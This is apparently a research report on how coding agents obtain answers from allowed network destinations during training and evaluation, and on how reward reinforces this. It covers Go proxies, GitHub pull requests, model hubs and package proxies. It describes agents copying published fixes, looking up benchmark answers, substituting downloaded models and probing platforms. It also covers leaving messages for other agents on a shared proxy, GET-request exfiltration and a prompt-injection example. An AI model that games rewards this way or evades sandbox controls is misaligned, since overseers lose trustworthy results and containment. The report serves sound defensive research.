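On PyPI, npm and the Rust index, an agent can obtain only what a maintainer chose to publish, and it has to wait for a release. Go has no upload step. A Go module's name is usually the address of its repository, such as a project's GitHub page. The first time someone requests a module, a public proxy fetches the code from the code host, packs it into an archive and normally keeps a copy.

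The proxy can also serve commits that have no numbered release. Go gives each of these a pseudo-version, a version number made from the commit's date and the start of its identifier. The requester doesn't have to know the identifier, because the proxy also accepts a branch name and looks up a recent commit on that branch.

The public Go proxy serves any later commit of a task's repository as a pseudo-version, so an agent can obtain the project exactly as it stood after the fix, before any release and without the unrelated changes a release would include. In the tablekit example, this would be like downloading the project as of 2 April, when it differs from the task's repository only by the fix and its tests. Go archives usually include the test files, since Go developers keep them next to the code they test. Zarov and colleagues encountered the consequences of this access while training Avalon-M1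 on Go tasks from SWE-rebench V2.

The repository is also available through many forks, which are copies under other people's accounts. A fork normally keeps the tags that mark releases. The researchers found that forks carry the same versions as the original, so blocking the original address is not enough. The researchers now deny the repository and its forks by name before the rule that allows Go modules applies.

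They present this as a property of the proxy and don't report how many agents used it. Their audits led to fixes for recoverable solutions in 14 of the 147 environments, but that number also covers answers in mounted files, repository history and code hosts, so the share that came through package indexes is unknown.

If a developer blocks GitHub but allows the Go proxy, an agent can still obtain much of GitHub's public Go code. The other package indexes overlap less with code hosts, but still considerably.

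| What a code host offers | PyPI, npm and Rust packages | Go module proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of each release | Usually; some packages contain only compiled or compressed code | Yes |
| Commits between releases | No | Yes |
| The project's tests | Often in Python source distributions and Rust packages, seldom in wheels | Usually |
| Other people's modified copies | Only if they publish them under another name | Yes, if the fork is public |
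| Explanations of a change | Release notes, where the publisher includes them | Release notes, where the repository contains them |
| Discussion of issues and pull requests | No | No |

The agent has less need for the missing discussions because the task already provides the text of the issue and the reward depends on whether the tests pass. The agent can compare successive releases to get a coarse history of the project, in which each step combines weeks or months of commits. For a small library with frequent releases, a step may contain little besides the fix.

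A package index also does not reliably link a repository to the names under which its code is published. The maintainers of pypdf published it as PyPDF2 until the end of 2022, so if they fixed a bug earlier that year, the first release with the fix is under the old name. If a developer blocks only pypdf, an agent can still download that release.

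## What code hosts, model hubs and documentation sites let an agent obtain

A code host such as GitHub also shows a project's work between releases, usually in public as soon as someone uploads it. In the tablekit example, anyone could read the fix on the code host when the maintainer merged it, 18 days before it reached PyPI, and probably some days earlier, while it was still a proposal.

### What one code host contains

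Developers allow GitHub mainly so tools can clone repositories or install a dependency straight from its source. A host-name rule that covers github.com, githubusercontent.com and their subdomains also lets an agent read everything else GitHub shows the public about a project.

| Content | What it is | What it gives an agent that has to fix a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Source files | The current version of every file on every branch | The repaired function, once the maintainers have merged the fix |
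| Full history | Every commit, with its date, message and diff | The fix by itself, apart from unrelated changes |
| Pull requests | Proposed changes, with their diffs and the reviewers' comments | The fix, usually its tests, and the reasons for it |
| Forks | Copies under other people's accounts | The same code at an address that a rule against the original doesn't match |
| Release downloads | Files attached to a numbered version, and an archive of the source at that point | Fixed source code, compiled programs, data |
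| Issue threads | Bug reports and the replies to them | A diagnosis, workarounds, often a link to the pull request |
| Programming interface (API) | The same records as structured data, with search | A fast way to find one pull request among thousands |

Pull requests are the most direct source of answers. The task's bug report, base commit, reference patch and withheld tests may all come from one merged pull request, so an agent that opens it sees both the solution and the tests that decide the reward. An issue thread adds less, mainly when a maintainer explains the cause of the bug in the replies.

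A developer can block the original repository and its known forks, but some programs include a copy of a library in their own source tree, and GitHub doesn't record these copies as forks. If one of those programs updated its copy after the fix, an agent can read the repaired file there. The developer would have to search for such copies one at a time.

GitHub's API makes searching quick, but without a login, GitHub allows only a few API requests per hour from each network address. Thousands of training sandboxes sharing an address would soon reach that limit. Web pages and file downloads have separate limits, and an agent that already knows the repository's name hardly needs the API.

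**Size limits** matter more for general-purpose resources than for answers, since a typical fix is a few lines long. GitHub warns users who add a file larger than 50 MiB to a repository, blocks files above 100 MiB, and limits browser uploads to 25 MiB. It recommends keeping a repository under 1 GB and strongly recommends staying under 5 GB.

Releases can hold much more. According to GitHub's *About releases*, one release can have up to 1,000 files of just under 2 GiB each, with no limit on total size or download traffic. GitHub's guidance on large files instead bases the maximum file size on the account's plan for Git Large File Storage, which keeps large files outside the repository. That maximum is 2 GB on the Free and Pro plans and 4 GB on the Team plan, according to *About Git Large File Storage*, so the two rules nearly agree for a free account.

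A full GitHub release could hold about 2 TiB, enough for roughly a trillion model parameters at two bytes each. That is over 200 times PyPI's default storage limit for a whole project. An agent that can reach GitHub's release files can obtain almost any program or open model published there.

### Agents that took solutions from GitHub

Superconductor, which makes a shared workspace for people and coding agents, tests agents on its own codebase. In 2026 it gave them specifications inferred from ten pull requests that its engineers had already merged. The agents could access GitHub during these runs. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* (Rajendhran) reports that agents retrieved the merged solution in 49 of 339 audited attempts. They reused it directly in 32 of those attempts, and read and relied on it without copying in the other 17.

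In the case that prompted the audit, an agent running the model Composer 2.5 searched the repository's pull requests, fetched the current main branch, found the commit containing the solution and applied it to its own copy. The behaviour was uncommon until the company tested Grok 4.5, which retrieved the solution in 20 of 30 attempts.

Not all 49 cases depended on the network. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes answers already in an agent's environment from answers it retrieves from the web, because network isolation stops only web retrieval. Superconductor's agents used both kinds. Twelve used GitHub's search, its API or the pull-request commands of its command-line client. Others found the solution in the history of their local copy or after fetching a branch, which also contacts the code host. The number of network retrievals could therefore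 be well above 12, or slightly below if some agents searched GitHub but took the code from local history.

Superconductor then removed the later history from each sandbox and blocked GitHub. In the repeated runs, the audit found no trace of the merged commits, and only two agents tried to fetch more history. Grok 4.5, running in the coding tool Cursor at its highest effort setting, fell from first place to eighth. Because the company made both changes together, the drop doesn't show how much GitHub access had contributed to its earlier rank.

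These agents probably also had a GitHub login, since the command-line client normally requires one. Without credentials, an agent in a training sandbox could read only public material, but for tasks made from open-source projects, that includes everything in the table above.

In an earlier review, published in late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same behaviour much less often. CAISI had left the internet open during SWE-bench Verified runs so that agents could install dependencies. OpenAI's o3 solved two of 498 tasks after reading a newer version of the code, and CAISI found no such case for four other models. Some of o3's lookups went to GitHub and some through the package installer. In one transcript, the model wrote that it would download the fix's diff as "a lesson".

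The rates of 2 in 498 and 49 in 339 come from different models, tasks and tools, so the difference between them doesn't measure a trend. Both networks were open to GitHub, so the results show what a permitted code host can supply and that some agents take it. This also happens in training. In one audit, Zarov and colleagues found that 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the repository or a pull request's diff from GitHub.

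A solution that matches the published fix doesn't prove that an agent downloaded it. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), written for the company Endor Labs, reviewed agents on a benchmark of security fixes. It attributed 137 of 182 confirmed cases of cheating to the model's memory of its training data. The evidence included long comments, typos and vulnerability numbers that appeared in the published patch but nowhere in the task. In six more cases, agents read a fixed copy that was already in the workspace. One found a repaired version of the Mako library in a folder of installed test dependencies. Closing the network would not have prevented these 143 cases, and auditors need the agent's commands as well as its final patch to tell them apart from downloads.

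### Published solutions to security challenges

Code hosts also contain solutions to hacking challenges that are used in benchmarks. In CyBench, a benchmark of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, an agent must break into a program or analyse files to find a secret string called a flag. After a competition, players and organisers often publish write-ups that explain the solutions and sometimes include the flag. Many write-ups are in GitHub repositories, and others are on personal blogs or competition sites.

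For *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Stein, Brown and colleagues examined 464 successful CyBench runs. According to the summary in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), agents in 16 of those runs (3.4%) had searched for public write-ups or overwritten tests, so at most 16 involved write-ups. Any agent that read a write-up must have had access to at least part of the web. In its own CyBench logs, CAISI found three successes by GPT-5 and one by o3 that depended on answers from the internet.

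Kouremetis and colleagues then measured a much higher rate of cheating than Stein and colleagues had. They ran 22 models on 23 CyBench challenges in sandboxes with open network access and tools for searching the web and fetching pages. When the agents were not told to avoid cheating, 78 of their 210 successes (37%) involved it, nearly always through web search. But Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search as cheating if the query named the challenge or the competition, even if the agent found nothing useful. Stein and colleagues counted only successful runs and looked for confirmed use of a solution, which partly explains their lower figure.

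Instructions changed how often agents used this access. When the prompt threatened automatic failure for looking up solutions, only 11 of 185 successes involved cheating, even though the network was just as open as before. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, also runs with open internet. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* lists online solutions as the most frequent loophole, and the maintainers now give attempts that use them a score of zero.

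A typical developer allowlist would have blocked many of the blogs and competition sites in these cases but still allowed the write-ups on GitHub. An agent limited to the allowlist would have no general search engine, but it could search GitHub for the challenge's name, which is usually distinctive enough to find a write-up.

### Models and datasets on the same hub

Machine-learning tasks often need a model hub, a service where people publish trained models. Hugging Face's hub holds models, datasets and small web applications, each stored as a Git repository that can contain any kind of file. Storage for public repositories is free, according to Hugging Face's *Storage limits*, and some files on the hub are terabytes in size.

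Zarov and colleagues let agents in Avalon-M1's machine-learning environments download models from the hub, but not datasets. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative ones. A pre-trained language model can already process text in general, but the agent still has to adapt it to the reviews. A dataset on the hub might contain the same reviews that the grader will use, along with their correct labels, so the agent could look up every answer.

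To tell datasets from models, the proxy has to read the path of each request. On Hugging Face's main site, a dataset's path begins with "datasets", while a model's begins with its owner's name. The site directs the client to a separate file server for large files. According to Hugging Face's *Xet*, one storage system holds the large files of both models and datasets, so a rule that checked only the file server's name probably couldn't separate them.

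**Benchmark answers** are on the hub because evaluation programs need them to calculate a score. Researchers publish benchmarks there because these programs can download them with one line of code. Some researchers gate the dataset, so users must request access, but anyone who has access can upload an open copy under their own account.

*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents that can search the open web retrieve benchmark answers from model hubs. The main tests used three search agents from Perplexity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, each agent retrieved a hub copy with the answers for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 2% and 4% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. In one log, an agent calculated its own answer and then replaced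 it with the one from the dataset.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. They also limited search results to Hugging Face alone, which resembles an allowlist with a single entry. Agents then scored well below what they reached with web pages from before each benchmark's release. The hub thus supplied the exact answer to a small share of questions but was of little help in general.

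These rates probably don't apply to agents with a shell. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from the hub, and Han and colleagues suspect that the agents' search tools couldn't read its dataset previews. A program in a sandbox can download the dataset directly.

The benchmark *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small base model, one GPU, ten hours and open internet access. The agent had to raise the model's score on a chosen test. The rules prohibited training on the test data or submitting a different model. A language model checked each run for violations and flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents. The table below lists some of the violations and shows what Avalon-M1's rule would have prevented.

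| What the agent used | Example | Would a rule against hub datasets have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test's own dataset | MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, each repeated ten times | Yes, unless the agent found a copy elsewhere |
| A dataset derived from the test | Claude Opus 4.6 used a coding dataset that includes problems based on the test HumanEval | Yes, with the same exception |
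| A finished model | Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's own instruction-tuned version of the model | No |
| Evaluation files in the sandbox | Kimi K2.5 read the scoring criteria of a medical test and wrote training data to match | No |

Some retrievals of test data may have been mistakes. On the hub, the data for a function-calling test (whether a model can correctly invoke software tools) are in a subset named "train". Rank and colleagues write that GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to recognise what the subset contained. An agent that downloads data by its label can break the rule without looking for answers.

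Kimi K2.5's substitution shows that model downloads are not always safe to allow. After failing several times to train the base model, the agent submitted the developers' instruction-tuned version instead. This would have greatly improved its score if nobody had checked, because the developers' instruction-tuned models averaged 51.1% across the tests, while the best agent reached 23.2%. When the task is to produce a good model, an agent can download one instead of training it. The same is true of many simpler tasks, since the hub has thousands of classifiers already trained on well-known datasets.

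A repository's type is also just a category that its uploader picked. A model repository can contain any file, so someone could put a table of questions and answers next to a set of weights, and a rule that permits model downloads would allow both. Copies of test data may also exist on GitHub or inside packages. Avalon-M1's rule helps a good deal by blocking the easiest place to find labelled test data, but it doesn't remove the data from every permitted destination.

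Avalon-M1's rule also blocks datasets that agents could use legitimately. In *PostTrainBench*, most training data came from collections unrelated to the test. Under the rule, the designers of such a task would have to put suitable data in the sandbox themselves.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 isn't evidence about permitted access to the hub, because the agents were supposed to be isolated and got through the boundary. It is also unclear whether they obtained answers there. Angulo and colleagues explain that OpenAI's first disclosure said the breach had reached an answer key, while the independent investigation concluded that the agents were after the scoring program. Rajendhran's account of the incident repeats the earlier version.

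### Documentation sites

How much an agent can obtain from a documentation site depends on who publishes there. These sites look like the safest to permit, since an agent mostly reads text on them.

**Sites with one publisher** contain what that organisation wrote. Node.js documents its own software on nodejs.org, and GitHub's manuals are on a separate subdomain, docs.github.com. Such a site offers reference pages and short examples for tasks about other projects, but it can be more useful when the task is about the publisher's own software. For example, nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are about the web framework Django, whose release notes list the bugs fixed in each version. An entry usually describes the bug in one sentence, without the code, so the agent gets a hint about the cause but still has to write the fix.

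Documentation hosting services accept material from any project. Read the Docs builds manuals from repositories that users connect to it, and GitHub Pages publishes websites for anyone with a GitHub account. Other services generate pages automatically from a package index. Two of them, pkg.go.dev for Go and metacpan.org for Perl, are in the Codex preset. An agent allowed to read documentation on these sites can read material from thousands of unrelated publishers.

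Documentation sites can also contain complete source code. MetaCPAN and docs.rs, which documents Rust packages, let readers browse each release's source files. Many Python projects write their manuals with Sphinx, which can add a page for each documented module showing its full source. Read the Docs normally keeps a version called "latest" that it rebuilds when the project's main branch changes. If a project uses both features, its online manual can contain a fixed function soon after the fix is merged, before any package index has it.

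Documentation sometimes shares a host with other content. Hugging Face's manuals, for example, are on huggingface.co, the same host as its users' models and datasets. Allowlisting that host name would allow access to the whole hub, so a developer who wants to allow only the manuals has to filter by path.

All of this is an inference from how the sites work. None of the audits described above counts how many answers came from documentation, and Kouremetis and colleagues explicitly do not treat documentation lookups as cheating. The common product allowlists also leave out Read the Docs, so agents in those products are less exposed than the general description suggests.

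Such retrievals would be hard to notice in a log. Suppose tablekit's manual is on Read the Docs and includes source pages. An agent opens the "latest" version to check which arguments the export function takes, follows the link to the function's source, and sees the six-line fix. The log lists two requests to a documentation site, just as it would if the agent had only needed the arguments.

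## How reward reinforces retrieval and moves it from one route to another

An agent may first find a published fix by accident, for instance on a documentation page it opened for another reason. Whether the model later finds such fixes more often depends on how the training algorithm uses rewards to update it.

### One retrieval among eight rollouts

Suppose eight rollouts attempt the tablekit bug. In seven of them, the agent edits the wrong function, fails the withheld tests and scores 0. In the eighth, it downloads the fixed release, copies the six lines and scores 1. Group relative policy optimization gives each rollout an advantage, which is its own reward minus the average reward of the group:

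advantage = reward − group mean

The mean here is 1/8, or 0.125. The retrieving rollout therefore has an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875, and each of the others has 0 − 0.125 = −0.125.

The update then makes the text the model wrote in the eighth rollout, including its commands, more likely in similar situations, and the text it wrote in the other seven slightly less likely. Liu and colleagues, who use this formula with groups of eight, apply the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generated in a rollout, so the formula doesn't identify which command mattered.

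The update can still reinforce the retrieval specifically. All eight agents probably read the issue, listed the files and ran the existing tests. Those shared steps receive +0.875 once and −0.125 seven times, which adds up to zero. The download and the copying appear only in the eighth rollout, so nothing offsets their +0.875. In practice the sum for the shared steps is only roughly zero, because rollouts differ in wording and length.

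Reward reinforces a retrieval route when one rollout takes it and scores better than other attempts at the same task. The agent doesn't need a plan to acquire resources, or any aim beyond the task.

If all eight agents fix an easy bug, one of them by copying, every advantage is zero, and Liu and colleagues drop the group. If four agents fix it themselves, a fifth copies the fix and the other three fail, each of the five successful agents receives an advantage of +0.375, so the update strengthens copying as much as working out the fix. Training reinforces retrieval most on tasks that the model can't yet solve.

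The strength of the reinforcement also changes as retrieval becomes more common. On a task that only retrieval solves, if four of eight rollouts retrieve, each receives an advantage of +0.5. Their total of +2.0 is more than twice what a single retrieving rollout would receive. When all eight retrieve, the advantages are zero again. Retrieval should therefore spread slowly at first, then quickly, and level off once nearly every rollout uses it.

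Some systems give rare successes extra weight. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Huawei training framework that also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This raises the lone retriever's advantage from +0.875 to about +2.5, while the +0.5 advantage in a group with four successes rises only to about +1.

Large batches make it likely that a rare route turns up. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on training its MiMo models, describes updates based on 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or about 25,000 rollouts per update. A route that agents take once in 10,000 rollouts would appear two or three times per update on average.

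Xiaomi also tried to stop rewarding retrieval. For many of its coding tasks, a second model compares the rollouts in a group. When it confirms that one of them depended on a leaked answer, the training program sets that rollout's reward to 0 before calculating the group's average. In the tablekit example, all eight rollouts would then score 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group. Setting the reward to 0 stops reinforcing retrieval, but it discourages retrieval only if another rollout solved the task without the leaked answer. If one did, it would receive +0.875 and the retrieving rollout −0.125.

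Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout Xiaomi's final training runs. Those runs also had a closed network and cleaned repositories, so the figure doesn't show how much the correction achieved by itself.

### A route learned inside the sandbox

Liu and colleagues measured how fast such a habit can grow. The container images for their tasks included a full clone of the project's repository, whose main branch was typically thousands of commits ahead of the task's commit and contained the fix.

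In a training run of a 9-billion-parameter model without any countermeasure, the share of rollouts that searched the history beyond the task's commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The searches were worth an extra 0.30 in mean reward (p < 0.0001).

The starting rate was high enough for the mechanism to work. If 5% of rollouts search and the searches are spread evenly over the tasks, about a third of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one that searches.

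This route didn't use the network, because the fix was already on the sandbox's disk. The measurement therefore shows how a model learns a route, but it isn't direct evidence of what agents do with an allowlist. It also comes from a single run and counts how often the model searched, not how often it copied a fix.

How fast the habit spreads matters because a countermeasure can fail unnoticed. Liu and colleagues wrote their cleanup so that an error in it would never stop a rollout, which also meant that a missing cleanup produced no error. In an earlier run, they didn't discover that it was missing until 240 steps had passed, longer than the habit took to become nearly universal in the measured run. They add that a tighter sandbox can correct an inflated test score, but a model that has learned to retrieve has to be retrained.

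Xiaomi saw the same behaviour in an experiment with another model, Qwen3-32B. Its researchers trained the model on images that still contained later commits and counted commands that search the whole history (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026).

Hiding only the commits that contain the answer may not stop agents from exploiting a repository's history. In preliminary experiments for *AuraForge* (2026), a project that makes security-focused coding tasks, agents kept exploiting the remaining history after researchers hid those commits. A feature usually develops over many commits by different people, so earlier and later versions of it were still available. The project now removes the entire history.

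### From repository history to the network

Removing the history doesn't change the reward for having the fix. Zarov and colleagues audited OpenSWE, a collection of repository tasks that had originally given Avalon-M1's agents the full history. After the history was removed, agents turned to GitHub for the solution in 24 of 66 sessions. Those 24 sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42.

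| | Sessions | Average reward | Total reward | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched from GitHub | 24 | 0.58 | 13.9 | 87% |
| Did not fetch | 42 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 13% |
| All | 66 | 0.24 | 16.0 | 100% |

Sessions that used the network to get the solution made up just over a third of the total but earned about 87% of the reward. In SWE-rebench V2, another collection of repository tasks, such sessions earned 11 of the 19 full rewards. In both collections, most of the success that training could reinforce therefore came from retrieved solutions.

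But nobody randomly assigned sessions to fetch or not, so the gap of 0.53 isn't necessarily the effect of fetching. The comparison exaggerates the effect if agents fetched more often on easier tasks, and understates it if they turned to GitHub mainly when stuck. The update compares attempts at the same task, but the audit doesn't break the rewards down by task.

A session can also involve more than one agent. Avalon-M1 trains groups of up to nine agents that share one model and one advantage, so when one agent fetches the fix, the update also reinforces what all the others in its group wrote.

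Zarov and colleagues think the agents turned to fetching because their previous route was closed. They don't report how often agents fetched from GitHub while the history was still open, so the size of the shift is unknown. Rates from Du and colleagues suggest how agents behave while the history is open. Before they added any defences, between 4.6% and 20.5% of rollouts read the Git history, and only 1.9% downloaded the reference fix. This makes sense, since an agent that has the answer on disk has little reason to download it. The models and tasks in that study differ from Avalon-M1's, so the two sets of figures can't be used as a before-and-after comparison.

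The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes the whole sequence in one project but gives no counts. The Qwen team removed the repositories' branches, tags and links to GitHub before training. Later in training, agents tried to restore the link to GitHub, clone the project again or download its history with other tools. The team responded by adding its command filter, then inspected rollouts manually and found that the filter had effectively eliminated the behaviour.

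That filter checks the command for a repository link. A command that installs a later release of the project contains no such link, so an agent could still move to a package index. *MiMo-V2.6* shows an agent doing this when asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest. The agent wrote that it would check the changelog or GitHub for a more recent fix, then installed a newer version of pytest and read the installed source code.

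Other rollouts in the same report took other routes to the same kind of answer. One agent downloaded a single Astropy file from GitHub, and another cloned the current version of Matplotlib. A third read the change history of a Django ticket. A fourth queried the package index for the existing versions of Sphinx, apparently as a first step towards comparing them. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a training framework, and *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of specialised coding agents, also report both history searches and downloads from code hosts.

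Because of displacement, a developer who blocks one destination reduces retrieval only to the extent that the remaining allowed destinations lack the answer. If GitHub is blocked, for example, agents may still get the fix from a package index or the Go module proxy. Zarov and colleagues wrote their current network rules in response to the audit's findings, so their figures don't show how agents behave under those rules.

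Displacement also has limits, because the next route has to exist and some agent has to find it. Before training, Xiaomi had a separate "hack agent" search the prepared environments for remaining leaks. Researchers closed the leaks it found, then ran the agent again. Several rounds exposed new weaknesses, but eventually the hack agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. The model in training may still find one that the hack agent missed, because it improves as it trains. *The Verification Horizon* therefore recommends watching the rollouts even after developers have closed the known leaks.

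### Answer lookup or a habit of acquiring things

These results could support the much stronger conclusion that training gives models a general tendency to acquire things from outside their task. Such a tendency would matter more than copied bug fixes, because the same destinations also supply general-purpose resources such as model weights and storage.

When an agent earns a reward by copying a fix from the network, every step that led to the copying receives the same advantage, so the update strengthens those steps too. They include looking beyond its own files, checking what it can reach and perhaps trying a second destination after a refusal. An agent seeking model weights or a place to store data would begin in the same way, which gives some reason to expect that rewarding the retrieval of fixes also makes these other searches more likely.

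Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest measurement of unnecessary retrieval in *SAAS*. They trained a model to answer questions with a search tool and rewarded only the final answer. By step 50, almost every rollout included a search. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose to nearly half. Yet the share of questions the model could answer without searching also rose, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

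The formula explains this, because it gives an unnecessary search in a successful rollout the same positive advantage as a necessary one. Tang and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty for each search, but the model then skipped searches it needed, and training collapsed around step 250. The agents were supposed to use search, and everything they retrieved was meant to answer the question, so the study shows that retrieval can become a default but does not show that it extends to other kinds of resource.

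There is also evidence that learned reward hacking spreads between kinds of task. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) deliberately trained models to exploit one reward and tested them on others. Training on code tasks alone raised the rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised cheating on code from 4.2% to 28.3%. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Anthropic found in 2025 that a model that had learned to reward hack in coding environments later showed sabotage-like behaviour in some evaluations.

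However, spreading from one kind of cheating to another is different from acquiring resources. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) interprets such transfer as a model learning to follow whatever signal the evaluator makes easiest to optimise. Such a model optimises for a high score, so it would fetch things from outside only when that raised the score.

Some of Avalon-M1's behaviour fits this description. In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler, and Zarov and colleagues altered the names and spacing in the test programs so that memorised outputs would no longer match. One agent responded by storing the answers in a form that ignored names and spacing. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. Here too the agent replaced a blocked shortcut with another, but the new one required nothing from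 outside the sandbox. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports that models trained to find loopholes in regulations similarly kept adapting after the researchers closed earlier ones. Switching shortcuts is therefore not, by itself, evidence that an agent prefers to reach outside the sandbox.

The retrievals were also narrow. All five examples in *MiMo-V2.6* concern the project named in the task, and in each one the agent was looking for the fix to its assigned bug. The fetches that Zarov and colleagues counted in OpenSWE were likewise of the task's own repository or pull request.

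Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the training platform in 25 environments, for instance by trying to interfere with the program that ran their commands. This is harder to explain as an attempt to look up answers. But the only counts they give, 23 of 146 sessions, come from a hacking competition environment, where probing is close to the assigned task. The attempts to interfere with the platform ended the agents' own sessions, and the researchers found no case in which an agent obtained credentials. They also don't report whether probing became more common during training, so we can't attribute it to the reward.

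If one general tendency lay behind all of this, a model that cheats often on one kind of task should cheat often on others. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine finished agents in ten categories of task, most of them with a planted opportunity to cheat, and found that the same agent's cheating rate could differ greatly between categories. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the existing fix in the software engineering tasks, but it cheated in every creative writing and knowledge work episode. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge work episode and in 2% of board games. These results favour separate habits over one broad trait. The evidence is indirect, though, because developers may have trained these models specifically against known coding shortcuts, which would lower the software engineering rate without changing the others.

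On balance, the narrow interpretation fits better. The training results show models learning to look for a published answer by whichever route works, so closing one route doesn't end the habit. There is no comparable evidence that the habit extends to things that don't help with the task, but none of these training projects reports a test that would have detected this.

Such a test would have to remove the answer but keep the access. Researchers could write new bugs for a private codebase, so that no fix exists online, and leave the network as it was in training. Because the agent can't know in advance that there is nothing to find, researchers would have to judge it by what it does after a search fails, not by whether it searches.

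| Test | Expected from answer lookup | Expected from general acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| No published answer exists | The agent searches for the fix, then returns to the code | It goes on to fetch material that the task doesn't call for |
| The agent has a sufficient tool and a more powerful one | It uses the sufficient tool | It often picks the more powerful one |
| Storage outside the sandbox is available but useless for the task | It ignores the storage | It saves files or credentials there |

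Parts of this already exist. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gives agents one tool that is sufficient for the task and another that grants broader access. The sufficient tool sometimes returns a temporary error, to test whether the agent retries it or switches to the broader one. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ranks agents' actions by how far they depart from what an engineer could legitimately look at. Its categories include fetching the fix over the network and probing a blocked network connection, so researchers could use them to distinguish a lookup from wider exploration in the logs.

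Tang and colleagues' method would help show whether agents fetch only when they need to. They run the same model with search switched off and on to find out which questions it can answer by itself. A developer could do this with coding tasks, then count network fetches on the tasks that the model reliably solves offline. Frequent fetches on those tasks would suggest that the agent fetches by default rather than because a task is difficult, although it might still only be looking for the fix.

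All of these tests need a baseline, because a model may have picked up the behaviour before reinforcement learning. The best comparison would be between two copies of one model trained on the same tasks, one with a working retrieval route and one without. Liu and colleagues came close to this by training 9-billion-parameter models both with and without the later history.

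## The package proxy as storage, message channel and way out

In the cases so far, agents mostly used permitted services to fetch material that others had published. But a permitted service also keeps records, serves other users and makes its own connections, and an agent may be able to use all of these. Developers often install a package proxy as a safer substitute for direct access to public indexes, yet it can give agents storage, a message channel and a route to the internet.

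### What an ordinary download leaves behind

JFrog's Artifactory is a package proxy that organisations can run on their own servers. According to JFrog's *Remote Repositories*, it caches packages from an outside index, and when someone requests a package that isn't in the cache, it fetches the package and saves it there before passing it on. An ordinary download can therefore also write to the proxy.

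JFrog's read permission covers only packages that are already in the cache. To install anything new, a user needs a second permission, Deploy/Cache, which lets the proxy save files at that user's request. JFrog doesn't intend this permission to allow direct uploads, and its documentation states that users cannot add their own files to a proxy repository.

Even within these rules, a shared proxy weakens the separation between sandboxes. Suppose an agent working on the tablekit bug requests version 3.4.1. The proxy keeps a copy. If agents can list the cache, an agent in another sandbox can see that someone requested that version. The copy also stays available if the developer later blocks the proxy's access to PyPI.

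### What a read-only rule removes

A developer can try to make a permitted service read-only by restricting which HTTP methods the agent can use. OpenAI's Codex has an option for cloud tasks that permits only GET, HEAD (which fetches a description of a file but not the file) and OPTIONS (which checks what the server supports), so it blocks POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE.

| What an agent might try | With only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS |
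|---|---|
| Publish a package or upload a file in the usual way | Blocked |
| Open an issue or pull request through a code host's API | Blocked |
| Clone a repository with Git over HTTPS | Usually blocked, because Git uses POST to request commits |
| Download a later release or read a published fix | Allowed |
| Make a proxy fetch and store a package | Allowed |
| Put a message in the address of a request | Allowed |

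In an example attack from OpenAI's documentation, a bug report contains a hidden instruction to send the latest commit message to an outside server, and the agent obeys with a POST request. This option would block that request, but a commit message is usually short enough to fit in the address of a GET request. An attack modified to use GET would work only if the allowlist permitted the server.

A read-only rule does little to keep answers from agents in training, because an agent can download a published fix with a GET request. The rule does more to limit storage and communication, since it blocks the usual ways to upload. But the effect of a GET request depends on the server. By convention the request changes nothing, yet many servers record the requested address, and a caching proxy may store the file. If other agents can see what was recorded or stored, an agent can leave them a message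 using only GET requests.

### The isolation OpenAI intended

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a proxy of this kind. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described a highly isolated test environment whose agents could use the network only to install packages through an internal proxy. The proxy was a self-hosted copy of Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company used it to make installation more reliable and to spare sandboxes from contacting public indexes directly.

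The same research platform ran both training and evaluation, and its network rules varied by task. Some tasks were meant to have no internet, while others could read websites through a web cache that OpenAI controlled. Many workloads used the same credentials for the package proxy, which had its own internet connection for downloading packages.

### Incidents during training

Agents misused the proxy in training weeks before the July evaluation, and the tasks that OpenAI describes had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it couldn't reach them. OpenAI hadn't meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to get the files through the proxy, and left a file on the proxy while trying.

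Four days later, another agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't access. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the proxy: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files, so they didn't need a vulnerability to do this.

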